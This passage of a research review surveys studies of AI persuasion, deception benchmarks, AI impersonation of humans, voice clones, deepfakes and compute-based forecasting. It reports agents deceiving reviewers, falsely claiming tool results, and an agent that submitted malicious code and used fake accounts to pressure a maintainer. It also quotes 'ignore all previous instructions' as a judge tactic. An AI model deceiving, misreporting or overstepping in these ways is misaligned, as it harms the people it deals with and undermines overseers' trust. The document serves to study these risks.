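The researchers also gave the chatbots one of eight sets of instructions. The plain version, which only told the chatbot to be as persuasive as it could, moved opinions by 8.3 points. The most effective version, which told it to lead with evidence and new facts, moved opinions by 10.6 points. Two methods that human campaigners use did worse than the plain instructions: moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks questions and listens before making a case.

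To find out why, the researchers counted the fact-checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Instructions that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.77. The interval around that figure is wide, from 0.09 to 0.99, partly because the researchers compared only eight sets of instructions. Each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasive effect. When told to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise.

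Claim density explains only part of the reward model's effect. The Llama models made 1.15 more claims per conversation when the reward model selected their replies. At 0.30 points per claim, those extra claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points the models gained. The reward model must also have selected for something else, perhaps claims that suited the conversation better.

Chatbots seem to favour information even when no one asks them to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) examined everyday chatbot conversations and found persuasive strategies in virtually all of them, mostly appeals to logic or numbers. People answering similar questions on Reddit more often appealed to negative emotions or to the experience of non-experts.

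### Slowing the AI down

Hackenburg and colleagues tested this more directly in the 2026 experiments by limiting some AI systems to the elite debaters' typing speed and message length. The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. That erased the AI's lead over the coached debaters, leaving a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

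Participants' ratings suggest that the limits mainly removed information. With the limits, participants rated the AI's arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower on 100-point scales. They rated how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was to talk to 6 or 7 points lower, and it seemed more human to them.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The researchers used a logarithmic scale for claims, so going from 5 to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. These diminishing returns fit the slowed AI's results better than the 2025 slope of 0.30 points per claim does. At that slope, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 7.5 points, but the actual reduction was 4.2 points.

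The tie with the debaters also shows that persuasiveness depends on more than the number of claims. Coaching had increased the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies they made fewer than five, yet they matched an AI that made 12. Their conversations were also shorter, at 4.7 turns against 6.4. The debaters apparently persuaded more with each claim, while the unrestricted AI won by making many more claims.

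It is not clear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. People may also take a long list as a sign that the case is strong. The researchers can't distinguish these explanations with their data. They found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than word count did, and that confident wording did not explain the AI's lead.

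Claim density may also be a poor predictor of whether people act. Hackenburg and colleagues note that in earlier work, information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. In the charity experiment, participants rated Claude higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques in the questionnaire. The biggest difference, 15 points, was for encouraging concrete plans to act. However, participants who had been convinced may have rated their partner higher on everything.

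### When asking for information backfires

Telling a model to use information doesn't always make it more persuasive. Chen and colleagues (2026) used the information instructions from the *Levers* experiments and found no overall benefit. The table shows the effect on yes/no support in percentage points, averaged over immigration and the minimum wage.

| Model | Plain instructions | Information instructions |
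|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The improvements for Claude and Grok are small enough to be due to chance. The drop for GPT-4.1 is well outside its margin of error, and the drop for GPT-5 is even larger, although its estimates are less precise. Instructions that worked on the models of early 2025 can therefore make a newer model much less persuasive.

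To look for an explanation, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each of ten persuasive strategies. Use of named sources, evidence and numbers had almost no relationship with opinion change. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the person sign a petition, had the strongest positive relationship. Each additional point on that rating was associated with 0.38 points more opinion change on a five-point scale. GPT-5 made unusually many of these suggestions under the plain instructions, which may be why it did so well.

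Cause and effect could easily be reversed in these relationships. A chatbot may suggest a petition because the person has already been persuaded, and cite more studies because they haven't been. The ratings also don't measure claim density, since a chatbot can make many factual claims without naming a source. Chen and colleagues' results give good reason to doubt that the information instructions work for every model, but they are weaker evidence against a link between claim density and persuasion.

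### Accuracy

Most of the claims in the *Levers* experiments were accurate. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each one from 0 to 100, and 81% scored above 50. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. With the information instructions, the share of accurate claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. That version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the August 2024 one. Selection by the reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

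The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. The average effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conditions. The AI made 22.5 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30% of them were inaccurate instead of 16%. That is about seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one.

The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the cause of persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it was no more persuasive. However, its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying works. In the last of the 2025 studies, each additional accurate claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion. The figure was 0.30 points lower for an inaccurate claim, so false claims added almost nothing. In the 2026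 data, however, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

More persuasive models aren't always less accurate. Among open-weight models with identical post-training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Supervised fine-tuning on successful conversations made the Llama models 4.9 percentage points more accurate without making them less persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

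Listeners did little to penalise false claims. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. Their answers had a correlation of only 0.05 with the actual share of inaccurate claims. Participants' sense that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

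## Are AI systems getting better at deceiving?

Language models have become better at deceiving when someone gives them a reason to. It is less clear whether newer models deceive more often unasked, because more capable models do so less in some tests and slightly more in others.

The question is hard to answer partly because "better at deceiving" can mean that a model is more able to create and sustain a false belief, more willing to do so when told to, or more likely to do so unasked. Suppose a shop tells its chatbot to say that a late parcel is on its way when it isn't. One model might agree, then contradict itself when a customer asks for the tracking number. Another might refuse. A third, given no such instruction, might still invent a dispatch date if complaints count against it.

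### Early tests and games

Psychologists use false-belief tasks to test whether children understand that other people can be wrong. In a 2024 paper in the journal PNAS, Thilo Hagendorff gave similar tasks to language models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, describes a scenario in which a burglar asks where an expensive item is. GPT-4 consistently suggested pointing to the wrong room, while an older GPT-3 model failed even in simple scenarios. According to the review, the improvement could have come from larger models, memorised text or newer training methods.

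The tasks measured whether a model could work out which answer would mislead. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that the prompts supplied the goal and stated who knew what, so the results don't show that a model would form such a goal by itself.

In a famous anecdote recounted in *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 pretended to be visually impaired so that a human worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit would help it past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. One episode doesn't provide a success rate or a comparison with other models.

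Researchers then turned to social deduction games, in which some players have secret roles and the others try to unmask them. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested 38 models in situations where admitting their role would probably lose them the game, and every model lied at least once. But some models had only two trials, and players win such games by lying, so the result mostly shows that models will lie when the game calls for it.

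*WOLF* uses the party game Werewolf, with two werewolves hidden among eight players. The werewolves won 70 of 100 games and the villagers won 10. Speakers privately labelled each of their statements honest or deceptive, and the other players judged it too. Those judgments matched the labels 52% of the time. Speakers labelled about 70% of statements deceptive, so a player who judged every statement deceptive would have matched the labels more often.

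The labels are a bigger problem. In the abstract, 31% of werewolf turns are deceptive, but in the results table, 56 of 74 werewolf statements are, or 76%. Ordinary villagers, who have no secret role to hide, labelled 71% of their own statements deceptive, so the labels barely distinguish them from werewolves. Agarwal and colleagues hypothesized that models' ability to deceive grows faster than their ability to detect deception. Their results can't test this because the paper doesn't name the model used or compare it with an older one.

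### Deception on request

The quiz experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* is better evidence that models can mislead people, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet talked people into wrong answers more often than paid human persuaders did. Models can also sustain a deception for longer than a quiz question. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), people chatted for a week with an AI posing as a human and trusted it more than they trusted a human partner who followed the same instructions.

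AI's advantage over people doesn't extend to every kind of deception. In an experiment reported in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence* (2026), people and a language model rewrote statements to fool a program trained to spot lies. The model was better than people at making lies look truthful, but it almost entirely failed to make true accounts look deceptive, which people could do. These results may not carry over to fooling a person, which is a different task.

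*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) tested AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and work through a task in many steps. In three office scenarios, one agent needed another's approval for something the second agent should have rejected, such as computer code with a security flaw. The researchers told the first agent to persuade, deceive or coerce the reviewer, and compared the approval rate with runs in which the agent simply made its request.

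| Instruction | Increase in approvals, all runs (points) | Increase when the agent followed the instruction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Deceive | 31.2 | 35.5 |
| Persuade | 18.9 | 17.7 |
| Coerce | 5.7 | 15.0 |

The two columns help separate willingness from ability. Coercion has a small effect across all runs partly because some models wouldn't do it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, refused in 95% of its coercion runs. Agents were much more willing to deceive, and deception also worked best in a separate scenario about scheduling a meeting. Agents told to deceive got their preferred time in 69.7% of negotiations, compared with 2.7% when told to negotiate fairly.

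The approval figures probably overstate the effect of deception somewhat. An agent told to influence the reviewer could keep arguing after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the reviewer's first decision. Some of the extra approvals may therefore come from having more chances to persuade the reviewer. The reviewer was also an AI, and a human might have been easier or harder to fool.

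### Deception unasked

In the same study, Smith and colleagues told some agents to persuade without making things up. Even so, 57% of those runs contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% of the runs in which the agent simply made its request. Some of these claims may have been mistakes, but a strong push to win an argument seems to be enough to make models say false things.

*DecepEval*, from October 2026, tests how circumstances affect deception. In a typical task, a tool reports that a file doesn't exist, and the test checks whether the agent claims to have downloaded it anyway. Each of the 1,532 tasks has two versions with the same facts and tools. One is neutral, and the other adds an inducement to deceive: pressure (such as a deadline), a reward for success, weak checking, or a conflict between honesty and another goal.

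The researchers tested nine models and used a tenth, Claude Fable 5, to judge whether each agent had been deceptive. They took the capability scores from separate tests of similar work. The percentages in the table are averages across the nine models.

| Type of task | Deceptive, neutral version | Deceptive, with an inducement | Deception by more capable models, with an inducement |
|---|---|---|---|
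| Using tools and reporting the results | 9.8% | 51.3% | Generally lower |
| Writing and testing code | 9.7% | 37.3% | Slightly higher |
| Long projects in which the facts change | 31.3% | 87.0% | No clear pattern, as many rates are near 100% |

With only nine models, differences between companies can easily hide an effect of capability or be mistaken for one. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 deceived at similar rates on all three types of task despite their different capability scores. With an inducement, Sonnet 5 deceived more often than DeepSeek V4-Pro on coding tasks (68% against 22%) but less often on tool-use tasks (36% against 81%).

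Good behaviour under ordinary conditions was also a poor guide to how models behaved when they had an inducement to deceive. In long projects, Grok 4.5 deceived in 3% of the neutral versions and in over 99% of the versions with an inducement. A company that tested it only on routine work would have considered it one of the most honest models available.

In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models for deception that the prompt did not induce, using logic puzzles about who can contact whom. Suppose Ann can contact Ben, Ben can contact Cara, and Dev can contact Eve. Ann can't reach Eve, because nothing links Cara to Dev. The researchers asked about the whole chain first and then, in the same conversation, about a shorter stretch with the same gap. If a model wrongly called the long chain complete but got the short one right, they counted the contradiction towards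 a score for deceptive behaviour. A second score measured whether a model consistently made the same kind of error, such as inventing links.

For most models, both scores rose as the puzzles got harder. Among open-weight models, both tended to fall as the number of parameters increased, but size accounted for only about a third of the variation (R² of 0.34 and 0.36). With only eight such models, a relationship that strong would appear by chance about one time in eight. Newer versions didn't consistently score lower. Qwen3 models had lower scores for deceptive behaviour than Qwen2.5 models, but GPT-4.1 scored higher than GPT-4o on both measures.

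It is doubtful that these scores measure deception at all. A model that loses track of 40 names may treat the chain as complete, then answer the short question correctly because it is easier. That would produce both the contradiction and the consistent lean without any attempt to mislead. Wu and colleagues accept that neither score is enough alone and rely on the two rising together, but one recurring error on hard puzzles could raise both.

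In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing AI agents on a hacking challenge. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the maintainer refused the code, and nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone.

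This is strong evidence that an agent can try to deceive real people without being asked, but the attempt failed. The conditions were also unusual, because AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off safeguards against hacking. Even then, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in only nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

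### Why there is no single trend

These studies define deception differently. Smith and colleagues counted statements that the scenario's documents contradicted. In the code-review scenario, agents often won approval by claiming things about how the code would be used that they had no way of knowing. The documents didn't settle whether those claims were true, so the researchers didn't count them. *DecepEval* has a broader definition that includes misleading actions and concealment, while Wu and colleagues looked only for contradictions and lopsided errors.

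Comparing results across tests can therefore be misleading. In *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a set of software-engineering tasks of two types, Claude Opus 4.8 deceived in 3.3% of tasks of one type and none of the other. In *DecepEval*, the newer Claude Opus 5 deceived in 20% of neutral coding tasks. The difference may come entirely from the tasks and the scoring, so these figures don't show that Claude became more deceptive.

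Most of the tests also don't try to deceive a real person. In *DecepEval*, the AI judge agreed with human volunteers on 97% of a sample of 100 cases, which suggests that it recognises deception well. But the judge has all the facts, so its verdict doesn't show whether a lie would fool a customer or be too clumsy for anyone to believe. *RogueAI* (2026) proposes a test in which a person questions two chatbots, one of them instructed to deceive, and tries to identify which one is deceptive. Repeating this test with each new generation of models would show whether people were finding it harder to detect the deception.

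Safety training also complicates the answer, because it can make a model less willing to deceive even as it becomes more able to. Results from *DecepEval* hint at this. With one inducement, Claude Opus 5 deceived in 58.7% of a set of tool-use tasks and refused in 24.2%. With four inducements at once, deception fell to 19.3% and refusals rose to 57.0%. The researchers suggest that the added inducements made the invitation to deceive more obvious, which triggered the model's safeguards.

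If that is right, a test with heavy-handed prompts could show deception falling from one model to the next even as the models got better at deceiving. This is a plausible explanation for the mixed results, but these studies don't establish it because none of them tracked ability and willingness separately over time.

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Smith and colleagues didn't control for this, and they note that a model might behave more safely, or might be less restrained because it expects no real consequences. The July incident raises the same problem, because AISI couldn't be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Newer models have behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is due to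 better training or awareness of being tested.

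## How well can AI pass as a human being or as a particular person?

In short typed conversations, people can't reliably tell a well-prompted language model from a human. Listeners usually accept a cloned voice as the person it copies, although they do a little better than chance when asked to spot clones. AI systems have more trouble with live speech and with fooling people who know the person being imitated.

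### Passing as human in text

A language model needs only written instructions to pass as human in text. The standard measure is the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden partners, one human and one machine, and then decides which is human.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran 1,023 five-minute games with 284 students and paid online participants. They then ran 396 15-minute games with 205 other people. A machine's score is the share of games in which the judge picked it as the human, so a perfect imitation would score about 50%.

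| System | Time limit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without a persona | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 with a persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
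| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% |

The persona was an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without it, GPT-4.5 usually lost, even though its prompt explained that it was in a Turing test and had to seem human. In earlier three-party tests, judges had picked out older language models more than 90% of the time.

Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, so they could tell it apart from people to some extent. They drew the wrong conclusion because it matched their idea of a human better than the real humans did. Jones and Bergen point out that the human partners might have done as well if they had also been told to play a slangy 19-year-old.

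Judges who knew a lot about language models or used chatbots often were not consistently better at the test. The most accurate judges typed nonsense or tried to override the machine's instructions with lines such as "ignore all previous instructions", but few did this. Switching to a less widely spoken language didn't help judges much either. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports 36 games in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to be harder for the model. Judges ended up right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in three.

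### Imitating one person in text

Imitating a particular person takes much more input. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to imitate the study's lead author. They didn't train the model further, but gave it a searchable archive of 434,085 messages from about ten years of his conversations, a 2,400-word autobiography, a personality test and notes on his writing style.

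Friends who had known him for two to 13 years then chatted for up to ten minutes about a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper. Choosing between the AI and another friend pretending to be him, seven of ten judges picked the AI. Choosing between the AI and him, 13 of 20 picked him. Both results are compatible with guessing, and the second is also compatible with friends recognising him 80% of the time. He was handling two chats at once, which may have made him seem less like himself.

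Only six of the 20 friends said afterwards that they had suspected an AI. Those who noticed something wrong mentioned catchphrases repeated at the wrong moment and too many emojis. One friend recognised the real man because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been for a bachelor party. The AI received the same messages but didn't take up the subject.

The rules made the AI's task easier by banning personal questions unrelated to the topic. In real life, a suspicious friend could ask about last year's birthday present.

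AI imitations of a particular person seem much more likely to fool strangers than friends. In *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), researchers built AI imitations from a volunteer's messages, and judges ranked real and AI replies by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. Five strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, ranked some of the AI replies above the real ones. Seven friends most often ranked the real replies first. The study covered only one volunteer, and it used a small model with 7 billion parameters, so a larger model might do better.

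### Cloned voices

Voice-cloning software needs a recording of the person and a text for the clone to speak. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) gave two recordings of each of 220 Americans to ElevenLabs, a commercial service that offered cloning from $5 a month. Most of the recordings in the study lasted only a few seconds.

In the first experiment, 304 people heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both, without being told that some voices were artificial. The typical listener answered "same person" for 83% of the pairs that combined a real voice with its clone, compared with 100% of the pairs of real clips from one person and 11% of the pairs from two different people with similar voices.

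In the second experiment, 300 other people heard one clip at a time and said whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. The first experiment is more relevant to fraud, because someone who answers the phone is wondering who is calling and probably isn't wondering whether the voice is synthetic.

Earlier studies that Barrington and colleagues cite found accuracy of 70% to 80% with less advanced cloning software. The drop suggests that clones have improved, but the studies also used different speakers and clips. Longer clips were easier to judge, so people might detect a clone more often in a long phone call than in these experiments.

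Later experiments have mostly found the same weak ability to detect artificial voices. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) tested 172 young adults, who did better than chance with cloned voices, but their confidence did not predict whether they were right. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to artificial voices without making their answers more accurate.

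In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played the openings of scam calls to 22 listeners and asked whether each voice was human or AI. The listeners were right only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and most of the human recordings were judged artificial by a majority of them. The clips came from only two human speakers and two artificial voices, so the result may not hold for others.

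Knowing the speaker may not protect people much from being fooled by a cloned voice. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that participants who heard the cloned voice of a professor they knew recognised it as a clone in only 37% of cases.

### Live conversation by voice

Speech-to-speech systems take in spoken words and reply aloud, so they can answer questions, unlike a clone that reads out a script. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded conversations of 20 to 60 seconds between people and nine such systems, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Online listeners then judged whether the second speaker was human.

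None of the systems passed. Listeners took them for human in 7% to 31% of cases, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for real people speaking Chinese. The systems' replies made sense and took account of what had been said, but their rhythm was too regular, their expressions of emotion were unconvincing and they rarely said "um". Artificial voices reading prepared dialogues fooled listeners more often than most of the live systems did.

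Listeners would probably have identified the systems even sooner if they could have interrupted or asked their own questions. The researchers had also evened out the pauses, so slow replies couldn't reveal a machine. But the systems were from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Faces and video

Older face generators produced random faces of people who don't exist. Current image generators can make a face from a written description, and using them takes no technical skill. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the newer faces are also harder to recognize as fake. Participants judged single images as real or fake, watched a video of one to three minutes about one generator's typical mistakes, did five practice questions, and then judged new images. The table shows the share of correct answers.

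| Generator | Year | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 2020 | 58% | 68% |
| StyleGAN3 | 2021 | 65% | 79% |
| GRAM-HD | 2023 | 70% | 83% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2024 | 89% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 82% | 94% |

Images from the oldest generator, StyleGAN, were the hardest to detect. Its mistakes tend to be small, such as mismatched earrings, while images from the two newest generators often looked too polished, which people notice without help. The comparison also favours StyleGAN somewhat, because its standard face models were trained on the same photo collection that supplied the real faces in the test. A fraudster could also make a hundred images with a new generator and use the most natural one.

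The training still helped five months later, when 342 of the 524 participants took another test and their accuracy had not dropped significantly. But it had to be specific to the image generator. A general course on all five generators made people 6.8 points worse at judging single images in the Stable Diffusion test.

Two video systems listed in *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) can work in real time. FaceFusion (2022) swaps faces and matches lip movements in existing video. VASA-1 (2024) produces a talking head from just a voice track and can control its gaze and emotion.

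People still catch many recorded fakes. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 viewers correctly identified 79% of real videos and 72% of deepfakes, and were equally confident about both. In a live call, however, a human can do the talking behind an artificial face, so the weaknesses of speech-to-speech systems don't matter. Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz write in *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) that criminals already use real-time deepfakes in video meetings. Experiments have mostly used recordings, so it is unclear how often people would notice a fake face during a call.

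### Why 50% is a floor

A test that asks listeners to tell real voice clips from fake ones can't measure further progress in voice cloning once listeners are only guessing. If half the clips are fake, guessing gives about 50% accuracy. Suppose that listeners judge one cloning program's clips with 70% accuracy, its successor's with 60% and the next version's with 50%. A fourth version might sound better still and need less recorded speech, but accuracy would stay at about 50%.

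Accuracy near 50% can also hide a bias. A listener who calls everything real gets every real clip right and every fake wrong. Researchers therefore often report sensitivity, written d′:

d′ = z(share of real clips called real) − z(share of fake clips called real)

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. A listener who guesses has a d′ of zero, however often they answer "real". In the second experiment by Barrington and colleagues, listeners judged an average of 67.4% of real clips and 39.2% of clones to be real, which gives a d′ of 0.45 − (−0.27), or about 0.7. Combining many people's judgments doesn't necessarily help. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), 47 listeners marked the parts of recordings they thought were synthetic, and their pooled judgments had a d′ of only 0.43.

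By 2024, people's average accuracy at detecting deepfakes was already close to chance. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers. Ceartas, a company that sells protection against deepfakes, gives the results in its *Deepfake Detection Benchmark (Quarterly)* as 62% accuracy for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 55% overall. These averages combine very different fakes, most of which predate current generators. Accuracy can also rise again when a new generator makes more obvious mistakes, as Stable Diffusion 3.5 did.

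### What could still improve

A five-minute text test can't show much further progress, so researchers need harder tests. Tripling the length of the test didn't help judges, but Jones and Bergen suggest tests of an hour or several hours, which would better resemble a long-running scam. They also suggest recruiting experts as judges and paying people for correct answers.

Live speech has the most obvious room for improvement. *DuplexWorld* (2026) cites a benchmark in which voice agents working with realistic audio kept only 30% to 45% of text agents' ability on the same tasks. An AI caller that sounds human but can't follow a complicated request won't keep up an impersonation for long.

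AI imitations could also improve by showing more knowledge of the person, particularly when friends are the judges. The system built by Wellyanto and colleagues had plenty of information but often failed to use it. In the study by Guo, Zhu and colleagues, adding older messages made replies more like the volunteer's by automatic measures, but only up to about eight years' worth. Making better use of the available information may therefore help more than adding to it.

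The cost of a conversation can also keep falling after detection accuracy has reached the floor, so an impersonator could afford more conversations. Each reply from Wellyanto and colleagues' system cost 3.9 cents, so a game with 14 replies cost about 55 cents.

### Automatic detectors

Detection software can spot traces that people miss, but it has trouble with fakes from unfamiliar generators. Most detectors learn from labelled examples of real and fake media. A new generator may leave different traces, and compressing a file can blur the traces the detector has learned to find.

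The drop can be large. Ceartas reports these accuracy figures, which are best treated as rough:

| Detectors | Video | Audio | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source, in the laboratory | 96% | 100% | 94% |
| Open-source, on real-world material | 63% | 53% | 56% |
| Commercial | 78% | 89% | 82% |

Even 89% accuracy would be too low for screening every phone call. Suppose 100 calls in 100,000 use a cloned voice and the detector correctly classifies 89% of both real and fake calls. It would catch 89 fakes and raise about 11,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct.

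Li and colleagues tried nine general-purpose AI models as judges of spoken conversations, and none could reliably tell humans from machines. A model they trained for the task did well, but it may also be unreliable with new systems. Kohler and colleagues try to detect deepfakes without relying on flaws in the image. Their detector estimates where a caller is looking on the screen, which earlier detectors hadn't used.

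### Checking through another channel

People can also protect themselves without spotting the fake. A grandmother who gets an urgent call that seems to be from her grandson can hang up and ring the number she already has for him. This works equally well against a crude voice clone and a perfect one, because it depends on who answers his phone. A family password offers similar protection, provided nobody has shared it in messages that an impersonator could search.

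This defence fails if the criminal controls the grandson's phone or if people don't use it. Bhatti and colleagues cite research in which people went along with scam calls despite voicing suspicion. The defence is also less useful against fakes aimed at the public, since a voter who sees a fake video of a candidate usually can't ring the candidate to check.

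## How can the growth of these abilities be forecast?

Forecasters can extend past trends in computing power, test scores or costs, or they can ask people who are good at predicting. None of these methods has a proven record of forecasting AI persuasion yet. Costs follow the most regular trend, but extending it only predicts how cheaply people will be able to use an ability that AI already has.

### Extrapolating from scale

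Forecasting persuasion from scale requires knowing how persuasiveness rises with training compute and how much compute future models will use. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, each tenfold increase in compute raised persuasiveness by 1.59 points, which can serve as an estimate of the first.

The usual way to get the second input is to extend a trend in spending. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of findings from a research group that tracks AI trends, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. If the compute used to train each new model also grew fourfold a year, persuasive effects would rise by about one point a year:

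1.59 × log₁₀(4) ≈ 0.96

At threefold growth, the annual gain would be about 0.76 points.

But spending is a poor guide to the compute used to train any one model, because the money also pays for experiments and for serving customers. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the company's chief science officer. That is less than half the estimate for GPT-4.5 and less than a quarter of the estimate for Grok 3, both released in early 2025. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same compute.

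The statement allows for some exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN notes that the figure includes post-training, while the 2025 estimates are meant to cover only initial training. Vladimir Nesov replies that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. The figures for GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 are also outsiders' estimates, and Kaplan writes that public estimates for Claude have typically been too high.

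### Testing the 2025 slope on 2026 results

A back-test applies a forecasting method to a period whose outcome is already known. This one starts from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the most persuasive model in the 2025 experiments, which moved opinions by 11.76 points. In the 2026 experiments, the best human persuader moved opinions by an estimated 9.9 points, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI moved them 4.0 points more. The pooled AI effect was therefore 13.9 points, 2.14 points more than GPT-4o's.

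At 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in compute, that 2.14-point gain would require 2.14 ÷ 1.59 = 1.35 tenfold increases. The AI systems of 2026 would therefore have needed about 22 times (10¹·³⁵) as much compute as GPT-4o, or roughly 8 × 10²⁶ operations. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than an eighth of that.

The forecast depends heavily on the inputs. The table shows how it changes when the slope is at either end of its 95% interval, and when the 2026 figure comes only from the experiment with professional canvassers.

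| Points per tenfold compute | AI effect in 2026 | Compute needed, relative to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 1.59 | 13.9 | 22 times |
| 2.13 | 13.9 | 10 times |
| 1.07 | 13.9 | 100 times |
| 1.59 | 12.8 | 4.5 times |

The two sets of experiments also differ in ways that could explain the whole gain. In 2025 each conversation used one of eight sets of instructions, chosen at random. In 2026 the AI always had the information instructions, which had been 2.29 points more persuasive than the plain ones in 2025. The 2025 conversations covered 707 issues, while the 2026 ones covered ten that the debaters had picked because they expected to argue them well. Both samples were British, but the researchers recruited them separately, and the later conversations were longer. The 2026 average includes GPT-4o itself, however, which may have lowered it.

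The 2025 slope would predict an effect of about 12.4 points for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, about 2.6 times GPT-4o's estimated compute. That is close to the 12.8 points in the canvasser experiment, so the back-test doesn't show that the slope was wrong.

A forecast based on compute alone leaves out a lot, because people can make a system more persuasive without waiting for a larger model. For a model of that size, the predicted gain over GPT-4o is only 0.7 points. In 2025, better instructions or post-training could each add more than that, and the estimated effect of the best combination was 15.9 points, which is higher than the 2026 result.

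### Extrapolating test scores

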